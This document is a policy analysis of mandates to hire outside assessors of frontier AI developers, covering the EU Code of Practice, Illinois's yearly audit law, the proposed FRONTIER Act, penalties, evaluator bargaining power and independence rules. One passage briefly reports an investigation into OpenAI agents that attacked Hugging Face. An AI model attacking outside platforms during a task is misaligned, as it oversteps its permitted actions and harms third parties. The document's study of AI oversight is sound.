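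In the final text, the drafters kept the duty but narrowed the outsiders' work to model evaluations. The signatory estimates the overall risk and judges whether it is acceptable. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters said they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. This partly answers the complaint about burden, since the companies they had in mind were among the richest in the industry. It also suggests that the Code alone creates only a small market for evaluators.

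The critics' legal argument still matters for a developer that does not sign the Code, such as Meta. Meta must comply with the AI Act, which requires model evaluation and adversarial testing, but nothing in the Act plainly obliges it to use an outside assessor. The Commission might find Meta's internal testing inadequate and ask for more, but by not signing the Code, Meta avoids the only explicit duty to hire an assessor.

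There is little public evidence of how signatories have complied. A signatory that relies on an exemption must justify it in a confidential report to the AI Office. METR evaluated GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shortly after the Act's duties for such models took effect. But OpenAI had worked with METR on earlier models, before the Code existed, so METR might have evaluated GPT-5 even without the Code. METR's evaluation also covered autonomous abilities, which isn't enough to establish that outside evaluators assessed all four risks. Anthropic's refusal of the British test is equally hard to interpret, because Anthropic could have used other evaluators to satisfy the Code.

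### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois duty has neither of the Code's exemptions. From the start of 2028, or 90 days after first meeting the thresholds if that comes later, every covered company "shall annually retain a third party" to check its compliance. The text from the Illinois General Assembly has no exception for a company that has released nothing new or cannot find a qualified auditor. To maintain quality, the law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

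The auditor must check compliance with a whole section of the Act. Besides a framework, that section requires transparency reports for new models, summaries to a state agency of the risks from the company's internal use of its models, and truthful public statements about catastrophic risk. The audit therefore covers internal use, whereas under the EU Code an unreleased model may receive no outside evaluation.

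The duty to publish and follow a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor who began work in January 2028 would find almost no record of compliance. Most of the developers concerned will already have frameworks under California's law, which should help. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act sets no deadline for the audit itself, so a slow audit could push the first publication well into 2028 or beyond.

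Illinois offers one lawful alternative to its own audit. A developer may declare that it will comply with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, if the state agency has designated one. Among other things, the federal rules must require independent audits that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in Illinois. If the developer then breaks the federal rules, it also breaks the Illinois Act. The FRONTIER Act might qualify, but the White House accord almost certainly could not, because it creates no requirements.

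### The FRONTIER Act's two duties

The FRONTIER Act (*Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) would create two duties to hire an assessor. One would require a large developer to retain a third party for a yearly compliance audit, starting within a year of enactment. The wording is close to that of the Illinois law, but the federal auditor would check compliance only with the developer's framework. That framework might have to be more demanding than in Illinois, because the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Illinois lists the topics a framework must cover and leaves the substance to the developer.

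A very large developer would need the same audit and would also have to retain an IVO for continuing adequacy assessments, covering both its releases and its internal use of models. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. The EU AI Act already gives the Commission a related power, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Under Secretary make the developer obtain the assessment.

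The duty to hire an IVO would take effect one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as very large, whichever is later. The licensing rules would be due 180 days after enactment. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days and then immediately licensed such an IVO, the first very large developers would have to hire one about 18 months after enactment.

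It could take much longer, because the bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but none for granting a licence. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its assessment plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation. That standard would be hard to meet in a field that lacks agreed methods, and a cautious official might license nobody for years. During that time the duty would not exist, so a developer that wanted to delay assessment would have a reason to argue that no applicant was ready.

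The duty would be hard to escape once it began. A single IVO with room for one client would start the clock for every very large developer. The bill has no exemption for a company that cannot find an IVO with capacity, and it does not suspend the duty during a shortage. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, would report to Congress each year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

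The bill comes from a June discussion draft that, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), would have required large frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs both to verify compliance and to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The July bill lets auditors without a licence verify compliance and reserves IVOs, who assess adequacy, for the biggest companies. Audits can therefore start without waiting for a licensing system, but smaller laboratories get no outside judgment on whether their safeguards are good enough.

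Supporters see IVOs as a way to regulate a technology that changes faster than statutes. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, King praises the bill for licensing bodies to assess developers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. But this flexibility would leave much of what the duty requires dependent on rules and licences that an official has yet to issue.

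### What federal law would do to the Illinois duty

The FRONTIER Act would preempt some state laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. Under section 9, no state could "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents this as part of the sponsors' aim of uniform national rules.

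The Illinois audit is clearly within the area covered, but the bill does not define "new", so a court would probably have to decide what it means. If it means obligations that states create after the federal law takes effect, the Illinois duty might survive, because the state enacted it before the bill was introduced, although the duty does not start until 2028. If it means any obligation beyond those in federal law, the Illinois duty would probably be overridden. The sponsors' stated aim favours the second reading, as does the ban on enforcing state requirements as well as adopting them.

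If the federal bill overrode the Illinois audit duty, many developers would notice little difference, because the bill would require a similar audit. Others would no longer owe any audit. For example, Illinois would require an audit from a company that has $600 million in yearly revenue and trains a model above the computing threshold. If that company had spent only $700 million on AI development over three years, it would fall below the federal bill's $1 billion spending threshold, so the bill would not require an audit but would still stop Illinois from requiring one. If the Under Secretary later raised the thresholds, more companies would be in this position.

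There could also be a gap between state and federal audits, because Section 9's preemption has no delayed start, while the first federal audits could come up to a year after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, federal audits would start at about the time Illinois had planned its own, but passage in mid-2028 could halt audits in Illinois and leave developers without any audit duty for up to a year. The June draft would have limited its preemption to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Section 9 of the July bill contains no such limit, so states could not reimpose their own audit requirements if federal audits proved weak.

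### What a refusal would cost

A developer might also refuse to hire an assessor and accept the penalty. The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of two hypothetical companies, one with $500 million a year, the Illinois threshold, and one with $50 billion.

| Instrument | Conduct penalised | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Failing to make disclosures or follow the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
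| New York RAISE Act | Breaches of its disclosure and reporting duties | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| Illinois Act | Failing to have an audit performed, among other breaches | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | Breaching the Act's duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A little over 3% | 3% |
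| FRONTIER Act | Failing to retain an auditor or, for very large developers, an IVO | $1 million per violation per day | 73% after a full year | 0.7% after a full year |
| White House accord | None | None | 0% | 0% |

The Illinois penalty is small for any company it covers and trivial for the largest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $350 billion in revenue for 2024, or about $1 million every 90 seconds. The law's penalty section does not make each day a separate violation, and it provides for fines but does not mention court orders to carry out an audit. A company that expected an audit to cost more than the fine, or to expose something more damaging, could save money by refusing. It would then face a public lawsuit from the state's attorney general, which would probably hurt more than the fine if the company sells to governments and large businesses or is preparing a stock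 market listing.

The EU can impose much larger fines, but only for breaching the Act, not the Code. A signatory that skipped external evaluation without a valid exemption could no longer use the Code to show compliance, but the Commission would still have to establish that the company's own testing fell short of what the Act requires. Since the Act does not plainly require outside evaluators, a developer has several ways to avoid the duty that carries the largest fine now available.

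The FRONTIER Act has the firmest sanctions. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, confirms that the penalty for breaching the transparency duties would accrue daily, and the bill applies the same rate to a very large developer that fails to retain an IVO. The largest companies could afford even a year of these fines. But the US attorney general, and those state attorneys general who opt in, could also ask a court to order compliance, and a company could not lawfully keep paying fines instead of obeying the order.

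No American law in force today therefore forces a developer to hire an assessor. In Europe, signatories have the least choice when they release a new flagship model, because the "similarly safe" exemption will rarely apply, though they would still be excused if they searched for an assessor and found none. From 2028, a covered developer that refuses an Illinois audit will be breaking the law, but it can easily afford the penalty. The FRONTIER Act would let a court order a developer to hire an assessor, but for adequacy assessments that power would have no effect until the Under Secretary had licensed at least one.

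## Why a duty to hire someone need not strengthen any one evaluator

When a court orders a developer to hire an assessor, the developer still chooses which one, and can comply by hiring whichever qualified assessor asks for the least. The order makes it harder to go without an assessor, but an evaluator's leverage depends on how hard that particular evaluator is to replace, which a mandate may not change.

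### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessment costs the evaluator c = $1 million in staff time and computing. Going without an assessment costs the developer L, which includes lost customers, bad publicity and, once a mandate exists, fines and lawsuits. Suppose L is $5 million without a mandate and $21 million with one.

If only one evaluator is qualified, an agreement saves the developer L and costs the evaluator c, so the two sides have a gain of L − c to divide. With an equal split, the evaluator recovers its cost and takes half of the gain:

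fee = c + (L − c)/2

The fee is $3 million without the mandate and $11 million with it. These fees assume an equal split, but a developer in a hurry to release a model might concede more, and an evaluator short of money might accept less. Whatever share the evaluator can get, a larger L makes it worth more.

Now suppose a newcomer is equally qualified, equally trusted and free to take the work. If the original evaluator asks for $11 million, the developer can offer the newcomer $10 million, and the original evaluator would do better to accept $9 million than to lose the job. The bidding stops near $1 million, where neither evaluator gains from winning the contract. It stops there whether L is $5 million or $21 million, because the developer avoids L by hiring either evaluator.

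Real evaluators are rarely so alike. Suppose customers and journalists fully believe one evaluator, so hiring it saves the developer the whole $5 million. Few people believe an ordinary assessor's report, so it saves only $1 million, just enough to cover its cost. The more credible evaluator can bargain over the $4 million difference. If it splits that equally with the developer, it earns $3 million, which is $1 million plus half of the $4 million.

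A mandate adds $16 million of legal exposure. If the law accepts a report from either assessor, hiring the ordinary one removes all of that new exposure, so the difference between them stays at $4 million and the credible evaluator's fee stays at $3 million. If the law accepts only the credible evaluator's report, the difference grows to $20 million and the fee to $11 million. A credible evaluator can therefore charge for its credibility even without a mandate, but the mandate raises its fee only if the law rejects reports from the less credible assessor.

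Limited capacity changes the result again. Suppose five developers need an assessment and two interchangeable evaluators have room for one client each. The developers bid against one another, and the fee can rise towards L. It cannot rise that far if the law excuses a developer that searches for an evaluator and finds none, as the EU Code does, because going without an evaluator then costs the developer only the original $5 million.

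| Situation | Fee without mandate (L = $5m) | Fee with mandate (L = $21m) |
|---|---|---|
| One qualified evaluator | $3m | $11m |
| Two interchangeable evaluators with room for more clients | About $1m | About $1m |
| One credible and one ordinary assessor; the law accepts both | $3m | $3m |
| One credible and one ordinary assessor; the law accepts only the credible one | $3m | $11m |
| Five developers, two evaluators with room for one client each | Up to $5m | Up to $21m |
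| The same, but the law excuses a failed search | Up to $5m | Up to $5m |

A mandate can also help an evaluator by giving it other clients. Suppose a sole evaluator has time for only one job, and another developer would pay it enough to make a $2 million profit. It will not accept a smaller profit from the first developer, so with L at $5 million its fee rises from $3 million to $4 million. The second client raises the fee only if the evaluator lacks time for both, because otherwise turning one down just loses it money.

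### Bargaining over time and publication

An evaluator can use its leverage to get better terms instead of a higher fee. METR takes no money from developers, so it bargains only over terms.

Suppose an evaluator charges only the $1 million its work costs but wants two more weeks of testing and the right to publish without the developer's approval. If no one else is qualified, the developer should agree as long as the delay and bad publicity would cost it less than $4 million without the mandate, or $20 million with it. If an equally good rival will finish sooner and keep the results private, the developer has no reason to concede anything, with or without the mandate.

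Competition over terms can do more harm than competition over fees. Fees stop falling at about $1 million because assessors will not work at a loss for long, but an assessor loses no money by giving up the right to publish and saves money by running a shorter test. These concessions hurt the customers, officials and members of the public who would have relied on the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators already rarely get more than a few weeks for testing and often get only days.

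Evaluators could resist this pressure by all insisting on the same minimum terms. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers disclosure of who the evaluator is, what it examined and what limits the developer placed on access and publication. It also says that payment should not depend on the results. A developer could not avoid these terms by switching between members, but it could by hiring an assessor outside the group, and none of the large accounting firms was a founding member.

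Secrecy makes it harder for an evaluator to insist on its terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts privately and case by case. A developer knows the terms of every contract it has signed, while an evaluator knows only its own and cannot check a claim that a competitor accepted worse terms. Some developers also do not name their evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessment without identifying who did it. An evaluator that works anonymously cannot build the public credibility that would make it hard to replace.

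### How many assessors there are

Which of these situations applies depends on how many assessors can do a given task. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI, at a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes. METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in yearly funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had far fewer resources.

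Those figures are rough and almost a year old, and several of the paper's many co-authors work for the organisations it counts. METR has since raised more money and has probably grown.

For any one risk, a developer has fewer evaluators to choose from than the total number. Apollo concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biology and Irregular on hacking, while FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test whether safeguards withstand attack. A developer that needed a biology evaluation could not simply replace SecureBio with Apollo.

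Hardly anyone has done an adequacy assessment. No IVO exists yet, and the nearest thing is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

People disagree most about the supply of compliance auditors. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) wrote that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise reports no known established precedent for outsiders assessing a developer's risk culture or internal processes. But auditors have long checked companies against written rules, and the firms that do this for financial controls and information security are large, though they lack experience with frontier models.

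*Frontier AI Auditing* expects assessors' ability to meet demand to depend on how thorough the assessments must be. It defines four levels of assurance, with higher levels relying less on the developer's own statements. Assessors could not meet demand if every frontier developer asked for the highest level at once, and the top two levels are not yet feasible for anyone. Broad coverage is probably achievable at the lower levels. The shortage of assessors therefore depends partly on what the law requires, and it is much smaller if a light assessment satisfies the mandate.

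### Why the specialists are few

Money alone will not quickly produce more evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody on it can check the missing role's work. Such a team needs people who have done frontier work, and Khan, writing about CAISI, points out that this expertise barely exists outside the leading developers. CAISI could use special hiring rules to recruit faster but would still pay less than industry. Non-profit evaluators compete for the same people.

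Many of those people also own shares in the companies they would assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors, while including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. It recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that other team members disclose any they hold. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, which could prevent some people with the right skills from leading an audit. Stock market listings should ease this problem for people willing to sell.

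Legal risk may reduce the supply of auditors further. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue the auditor, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors might rationally decline to assess the riskiest systems, where outside assessment would be most useful. A large accounting firm can better afford a lawsuit than a non-profit with 20 employees, which gives it an advantage unrelated to its knowledge of AI.

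Computing costs matter as well. The Next Web (2026) describes an investigation, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote up for METR, into OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits. An OpenAI model read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages between them, and Greenblatt called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

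OpenAI supplied the credits for free. At full price, they would have used two-fifths of the $1 million assumed in the worked example, before salaries. A developer that gives credits to one evaluator and not another also influences which of them can afford the job. Heavy use of AI to read evidence may eventually let small teams take on more work, though Greenblatt's nickname for the method suggests that its quality is not yet good enough.

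### The accounting firms

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are the most likely source of extra capacity. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, said it was broadly expected that developers could use these firms for the Illinois audits. He also thought developers might turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

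The Illinois law suits the accounting firms because it requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and lets them rely on hired experts to meet its competence test. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, expect the large firms to find technical staff without much trouble, but to have more difficulty fitting knowledge of frontier models into an auditing method that meets professional standards. They think the specialist evaluators understand the models but test them instead of certifying compliance, and that many have research relationships with developers. Malackowski and Malackowski co-founded an AI assurance company and would benefit if neither group seemed ready, but their account of what each group lacks is close to Desai's.

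A partnership could supply both kinds of knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that large professional firms hire specialists as subcontractors or form consortia with them, with a lead auditor responsible for the scope, conclusions and reporting of the whole audit. This would let a small evaluator get paid work without having to win over the developer. But the evaluator would have to bargain with the accounting firm, which could decide how much of a troubling technical finding to include in the final report. The evaluator would have leverage only if the firm could not easily replace it.

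There is little evidence that the mandates are already attracting new assessors. EY (2026) announced on 19 November that its US assurance practice was creating a role that combines auditing with AI and engineering skills. But EY's ordinary clients now use AI too, so the announcement is weak evidence of a response to Illinois's mandate. Anthropic hired Accenture, though no American law required it to. METR's expansion relies on donors, who may be responding either to the new laws or to the new models.

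Supporters of mandates expect more evaluators to enter the market later. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued during the drafting of the EU Code that compulsory assessment would give new organisations enough certainty to enter, which would expand capacity and lower costs. They thought smaller developers would benefit most, since these cannot hire every kind of expert in-house. In *Show Your Work* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights similarly expects the Illinois law to encourage auditing expertise and methods to grow across the country.

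Their argument is plausible, and others have made similar predictions about neighbouring fields. *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy* (Miller, 2025) covers automated-decision tools, which only a handful of companies audited at the time. The bill that fits Miller's description, AB 1018, was still pending in July 2026, so nobody could yet observe its effect.

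If the supporters are right, however, each evaluator's bargaining position gets weaker. Developers would pay assessors less, and they could replace an established evaluator with a newcomer able to do the same job. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic asks governments to fund new evaluators and help them develop. Anthropic may sincerely want more scrutiny, but if the request succeeded, it would also have more assessors to choose from.

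### What a shortage does for each side

Until new assessors arrive, a shortage should favour the few that are qualified, and to some extent it already does. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, non-profit evaluators choose work partly by how risky a system is and partly by how much they expect to learn, for instance by trying a new kind of access. They do not sell their time to the highest bidder, so a developer that wants their endorsement may have to compete by offering better access. This helps to explain how METR obtained so much from Anthropic without a mandate or a fee.

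A firm legal duty could strengthen an evaluator's bargaining position. Illinois does not exempt developers that look for an auditor and fail to find one. If only two or three auditors qualified in 2028, they could therefore insist on long engagements and full access, and a developer that refused one auditor's terms might find the others already booked.

But developers can also cite the shortage to argue against having a duty at all. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposing AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said the field lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources for complex audits. The committee suggested that such concerns might explain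 why California had repeatedly considered audit requirements for AI but enacted none. Legislators had removed audit clauses from SB 53 and from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care.

The same argument failed in Illinois, where three technology trade groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress) called the audit duty premature because certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told WIRED that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the 2028 start date left time to prepare and that a compliance audit was a modest requirement.

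An audit duty that takes effect after a delay gives the few evaluators qualified today little of the advantage that an immediate duty would have given them. Developers owe no audit during the delay, and they should have more auditors to choose from when it ends. When the Illinois bill passed, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* said the field had roughly a year and a half to build up its expertise, and about thirteen months of that now remain. California's abandoned audit clause would not have taken effect until 2030.

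An exemption limits evaluators' leverage more directly. Soder and Oueslati proposed excusing a developer from outside assessment only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor, and the final Code also gives four weeks as an example of an adequate search. This rule is reasonable for a young field, but it means that the last available evaluator cannot credibly threaten to put the developer in breach of the Code by refusing the work.

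Developers can also respond to a shortage of specialists by hiring a generalist. An accounting firm that knows little about models may still satisfy the Illinois competence requirement, especially if it hires a few experts. Developers would then have chosen the kind of untested auditor that the trade groups complained about. Whether a shortage helps specialists therefore depends on how the law defines "qualified" and who enforces that definition. A strict definition keeps specialists hard to replace but could leave some developers with no assessor.

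The small number of developers also weakens evaluators. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States. If a specialist evaluator quarrels with one, it loses about a fifth of its possible American clients, and the other four may hear about it. A specialist that served all five equally would get 20% of its fees from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that in other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. Large accounting firms avoid this problem because most of their clients are not AI companies.

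### Compliance audits and model evaluations

A mandate is least likely to strengthen any particular assessor in compliance audits, because that market is easier to enter. The work starts from a written framework, and methods for testing whether a company follows its own rules already exist. About five developers would each buy one audit a year. The Big Four could do eight even if each firm accepted only two, and smaller assurance companies could do more. Fees would probably settle near cost, and a developer unhappy with one firm's demands could go to another.

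The firms might also compete on leniency, because frameworks leave room for judgement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points to commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check. One auditor might report that such a vague promise is impossible to verify, while another might find nothing that contradicts it and raise no concern. Both could defend their reading, and the developer chooses which of them to hire next year.

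An accounting firm could afford to refuse a bad contract, but would have little reason to if a rival would then take the audit.

Model evaluation is harder to enter. The Center for Democracy and Technology doubts existing tests and also says that assessors struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. A new evaluator needs to design a convincing test of, say, whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, find experts who can interpret the results, and show that its own staff and systems can protect dangerous information. An established evaluator may therefore remain hard to replace for years, at least for a particular risk. The EU Code could strengthen that evaluator considerably if the AI Office refused to accept weaker evaluators as adequately qualified and closely examined any claim that a search for a qualified evaluator had failed. If the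 AI Office accepted superficial evaluations or token searches, the established evaluator's advantage would come only from its reputation, as it did before the Code.

Adequacy assessment could give an evaluator the greatest leverage. If only one IVO had a licence when the FRONTIER Act's duty began, several of the world's richest companies would need that IVO to avoid daily fines and a possible court order. It could demand almost any fee, and probably any reasonable terms on access and publication. The official who grants the licences could prevent this by waiting until several applicants were ready, but that would delay the assessments and let developers use competing IVOs to bargain for better terms from the start.

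## What the independence rules forbid and what they leave to the developer

A developer may have several assessors to choose from, but Illinois forbids it to hire one it partly owns or to promise a bonus for a clean report. Illinois does not forbid subtler pressure, such as the prospect of next year's contract. The EU Code and the FRONTIER Act each set different limits.

### The Illinois clauses

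Illinois's rules on choosing and paying the auditor are four sentences long. The developer hires the auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the work, but it may not make any payment or its amount depend on the results.

The ban on financial interests has no minimum, so an auditing firm that owned $10,000 of a developer's shares could not audit that developer. The ban also applies in both directions, so a developer could not hire an assessor it had invested in. But the Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, and a loan probably does. An audit fee cannot count, because the Act allows one.

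Business partnerships are harder to classify. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic partnered with Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. The Illinois clause would probably stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic if the two companies shared the practice's profits, but probably not if Anthropic were only a paying client.

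The ban applies to the "third party" that the developer retains, which will usually be a firm. For the people who do the audit, the Act requires only that the report list their names and any conflicts of interest. An employee of the auditing firm who owned shares in the developer would apparently have to disclose them but could stay on the team. Readers would learn about the shares only when the developer published the report.

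The payment clause rules out a bonus for a clean report and a smaller fee for a critical one. It should also stop a developer from withholding the last instalment after reading an unwelcome draft. However, the developer could claim that the work was late or poor, and the auditor would have to prove otherwise. The report does not have to disclose the fee, so outsiders could not tell if it was unusually generous.

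The audit subsection gives no agency the job of approving auditors. The developer decides whether a firm is competent, and the state could challenge that decision only afterwards.

### The EU Code's definition and qualification tests

Samwald and colleagues define independence as the absence of dependence and control. Under the Code, an independent external evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies".

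The EU test can give the opposite result from the Illinois rule. Suppose a large accounting firm owns a few shares in a developer that provides 0.1% of the firm's revenue. The shares disqualify the firm in Illinois, but it would probably pass the EU test because it hardly depends on the developer. A small laboratory that owns no shares but gets 80% of its income from the same developer would probably pass in Illinois but would have trouble showing that it met the EU definition. The EU test is closer to what determines whether an assessor can afford to lose the developer's business. It is also vaguer, since the Code sets no percentage of income above which an assessor counts as dependent.

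The Code requires signatories to give evaluators model access and adequate computing budgets, so "operational dependence" can't cover everything an evaluator gets from a developer. It is unclear whether the term covers an evaluator whose other research also runs on one developer's free credits.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) offers some evidence that such support matters. The study examined twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and recorded who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access behind it. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were never more than partially independent. This result follows partly from the method, which counted the ability to keep an evaluation going as part of independence. The study's distinction between types of support is still useful. It treated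 a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's computing credits as only partly so, because the provider might withdraw them.

The Code is more specific than Illinois about qualifications. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing. The Code lists three indications of suitable expertise:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
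- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

These are examples, and a team does not need all three, but they would still make it hard for a developer to pass off a general consultancy as a biology evaluator. The Code is less strict about staffing, where a signatory may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough people. An evaluator that badly needs the contract could promise more than its staff can do, and a developer in a hurry would have little reason to question the promise.

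### Next year's contract

Illinois requires an audit every year, and its audit subsection does not limit how many years in a row the same firm may do it. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 in profit from each audit and hopes to keep the client for another five years. The law prevents this year's fee from depending on the auditor's findings, but the developer may award the next five contracts, worth $1 million in profit, to whomever it likes. A written promise to renew the contract in return for a clean report might count as an unlawful condition on payment, but an auditor's unspoken expectation of renewal would not.

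*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an auditor may feel this pressure even when its pay does not depend on the results, and that continued access can have the same effect as continued fees. Unpaid evaluators therefore face it too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators who work inside a developer, to reduce familiarity bias and the risk of capture. If the law limited an auditor to, say, three years with one client, it would do its final audit with no hope of renewal. Rotation would also discard what the auditor had learned about the company, a serious loss while so few people have the right skills. Neither Illinois's audit subsection nor the EU definition requires rotation.

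The Illinois subsection also does not mention dismissal of the auditor. A developer that disliked the direction of an audit could apparently pay the auditor in full, end the engagement and hire someone else. It has to publish a report only after receiving one, so the first auditor's unfinished findings could stay private, and the second auditor's report would not have to mention the first audit. The EU Code's "contractual safeguards" could include protection against dismissal for an unfavourable finding, but the definition does not list any safeguards that a contract must contain.

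An auditor that expects such treatment may soften its draft. An auditor with many other clients, or with donors, has less to fear, so the rules on revenue matter as much as those on dismissal.

### Consulting, revenue and changing sides

An auditing firm might earn more from advising a developer than from auditing it. Illinois does not explicitly forbid this, and it is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest." The law's reference to generally accepted auditing standards might limit the practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that strict separation between auditing and consulting is normal under the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. A court could decide that a firm that ignored this separation had not followed accepted standards.

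It could equally decide that the phrase covers only how an auditor does the work, not what else it sells. The Act does not name a set of standards, so it may be unclear which ones apply to a specialist evaluator that has never belonged to the accounting profession. The EU definition is similarly unclear. It does not mention advisory fees, which could create financial dependence if they were large enough, or firms that test safeguards they helped to design.

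Kalkar and colleagues summarise the Illinois law as requiring auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies. That summary is broader than the clause, which bans financial interests and result-based pay but does not limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client. Because the Act plainly permits fees and does not cap them, there is only a weak argument that an auditor who depends on one developer for income has a banned interest in that developer's survival.

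A cap would be hard to meet in such a small market. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that the limits used in other fields might be too low for firms that serve only frontier developers. Donations can replace fees, as they do at METR, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a large assessment industry. A strict cap would therefore favour big accounting firms over specialists who know more about the models.

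Staff can also move between auditors and developers. Under the Illinois audit subsection, a lead auditor could sign a report and start work for the developer days later. An auditor who negotiated for such a job during the audit would probably have a conflict to disclose, but one who only hoped for an offer might not. A former employee of the developer could audit the safety team they left a month earlier, as long as the report disclosed the conflict. The EU definition requires "suitable" conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't specify whether they must cover past or future jobs. The pay gap makes the problem worse for non-profits, whose employees may see a developer as their best next employer.

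### Licensing under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would apply nearly the same rules as Illinois to yearly compliance audits, including the bans on financial interests and result-based pay. But the bill replaces "generally accepted auditing standards" with generally accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". This change could matter because it weakens the argument that the accounting profession's independence rules apply.

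The bill adds a licence requirement for adequacy assessments of the largest developers. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. IVOs would report their sources of funding and revenue and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. Licence applicants would have to demonstrate independence from "the artificial intelligence industry" as a whole, whereas Illinois's rules cover only the auditor's relationship with its client.

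No IVO could meet this condition literally, because the bill also requires developers to retain the IVOs and presumably to pay them. The official would have to decide how much industry money an independent body can accept. A strict standard might exclude an accounting firm that sells AI consulting, or even a non-profit that uses free credits, while a lenient one might only bar AI companies from owning or running the IVO.

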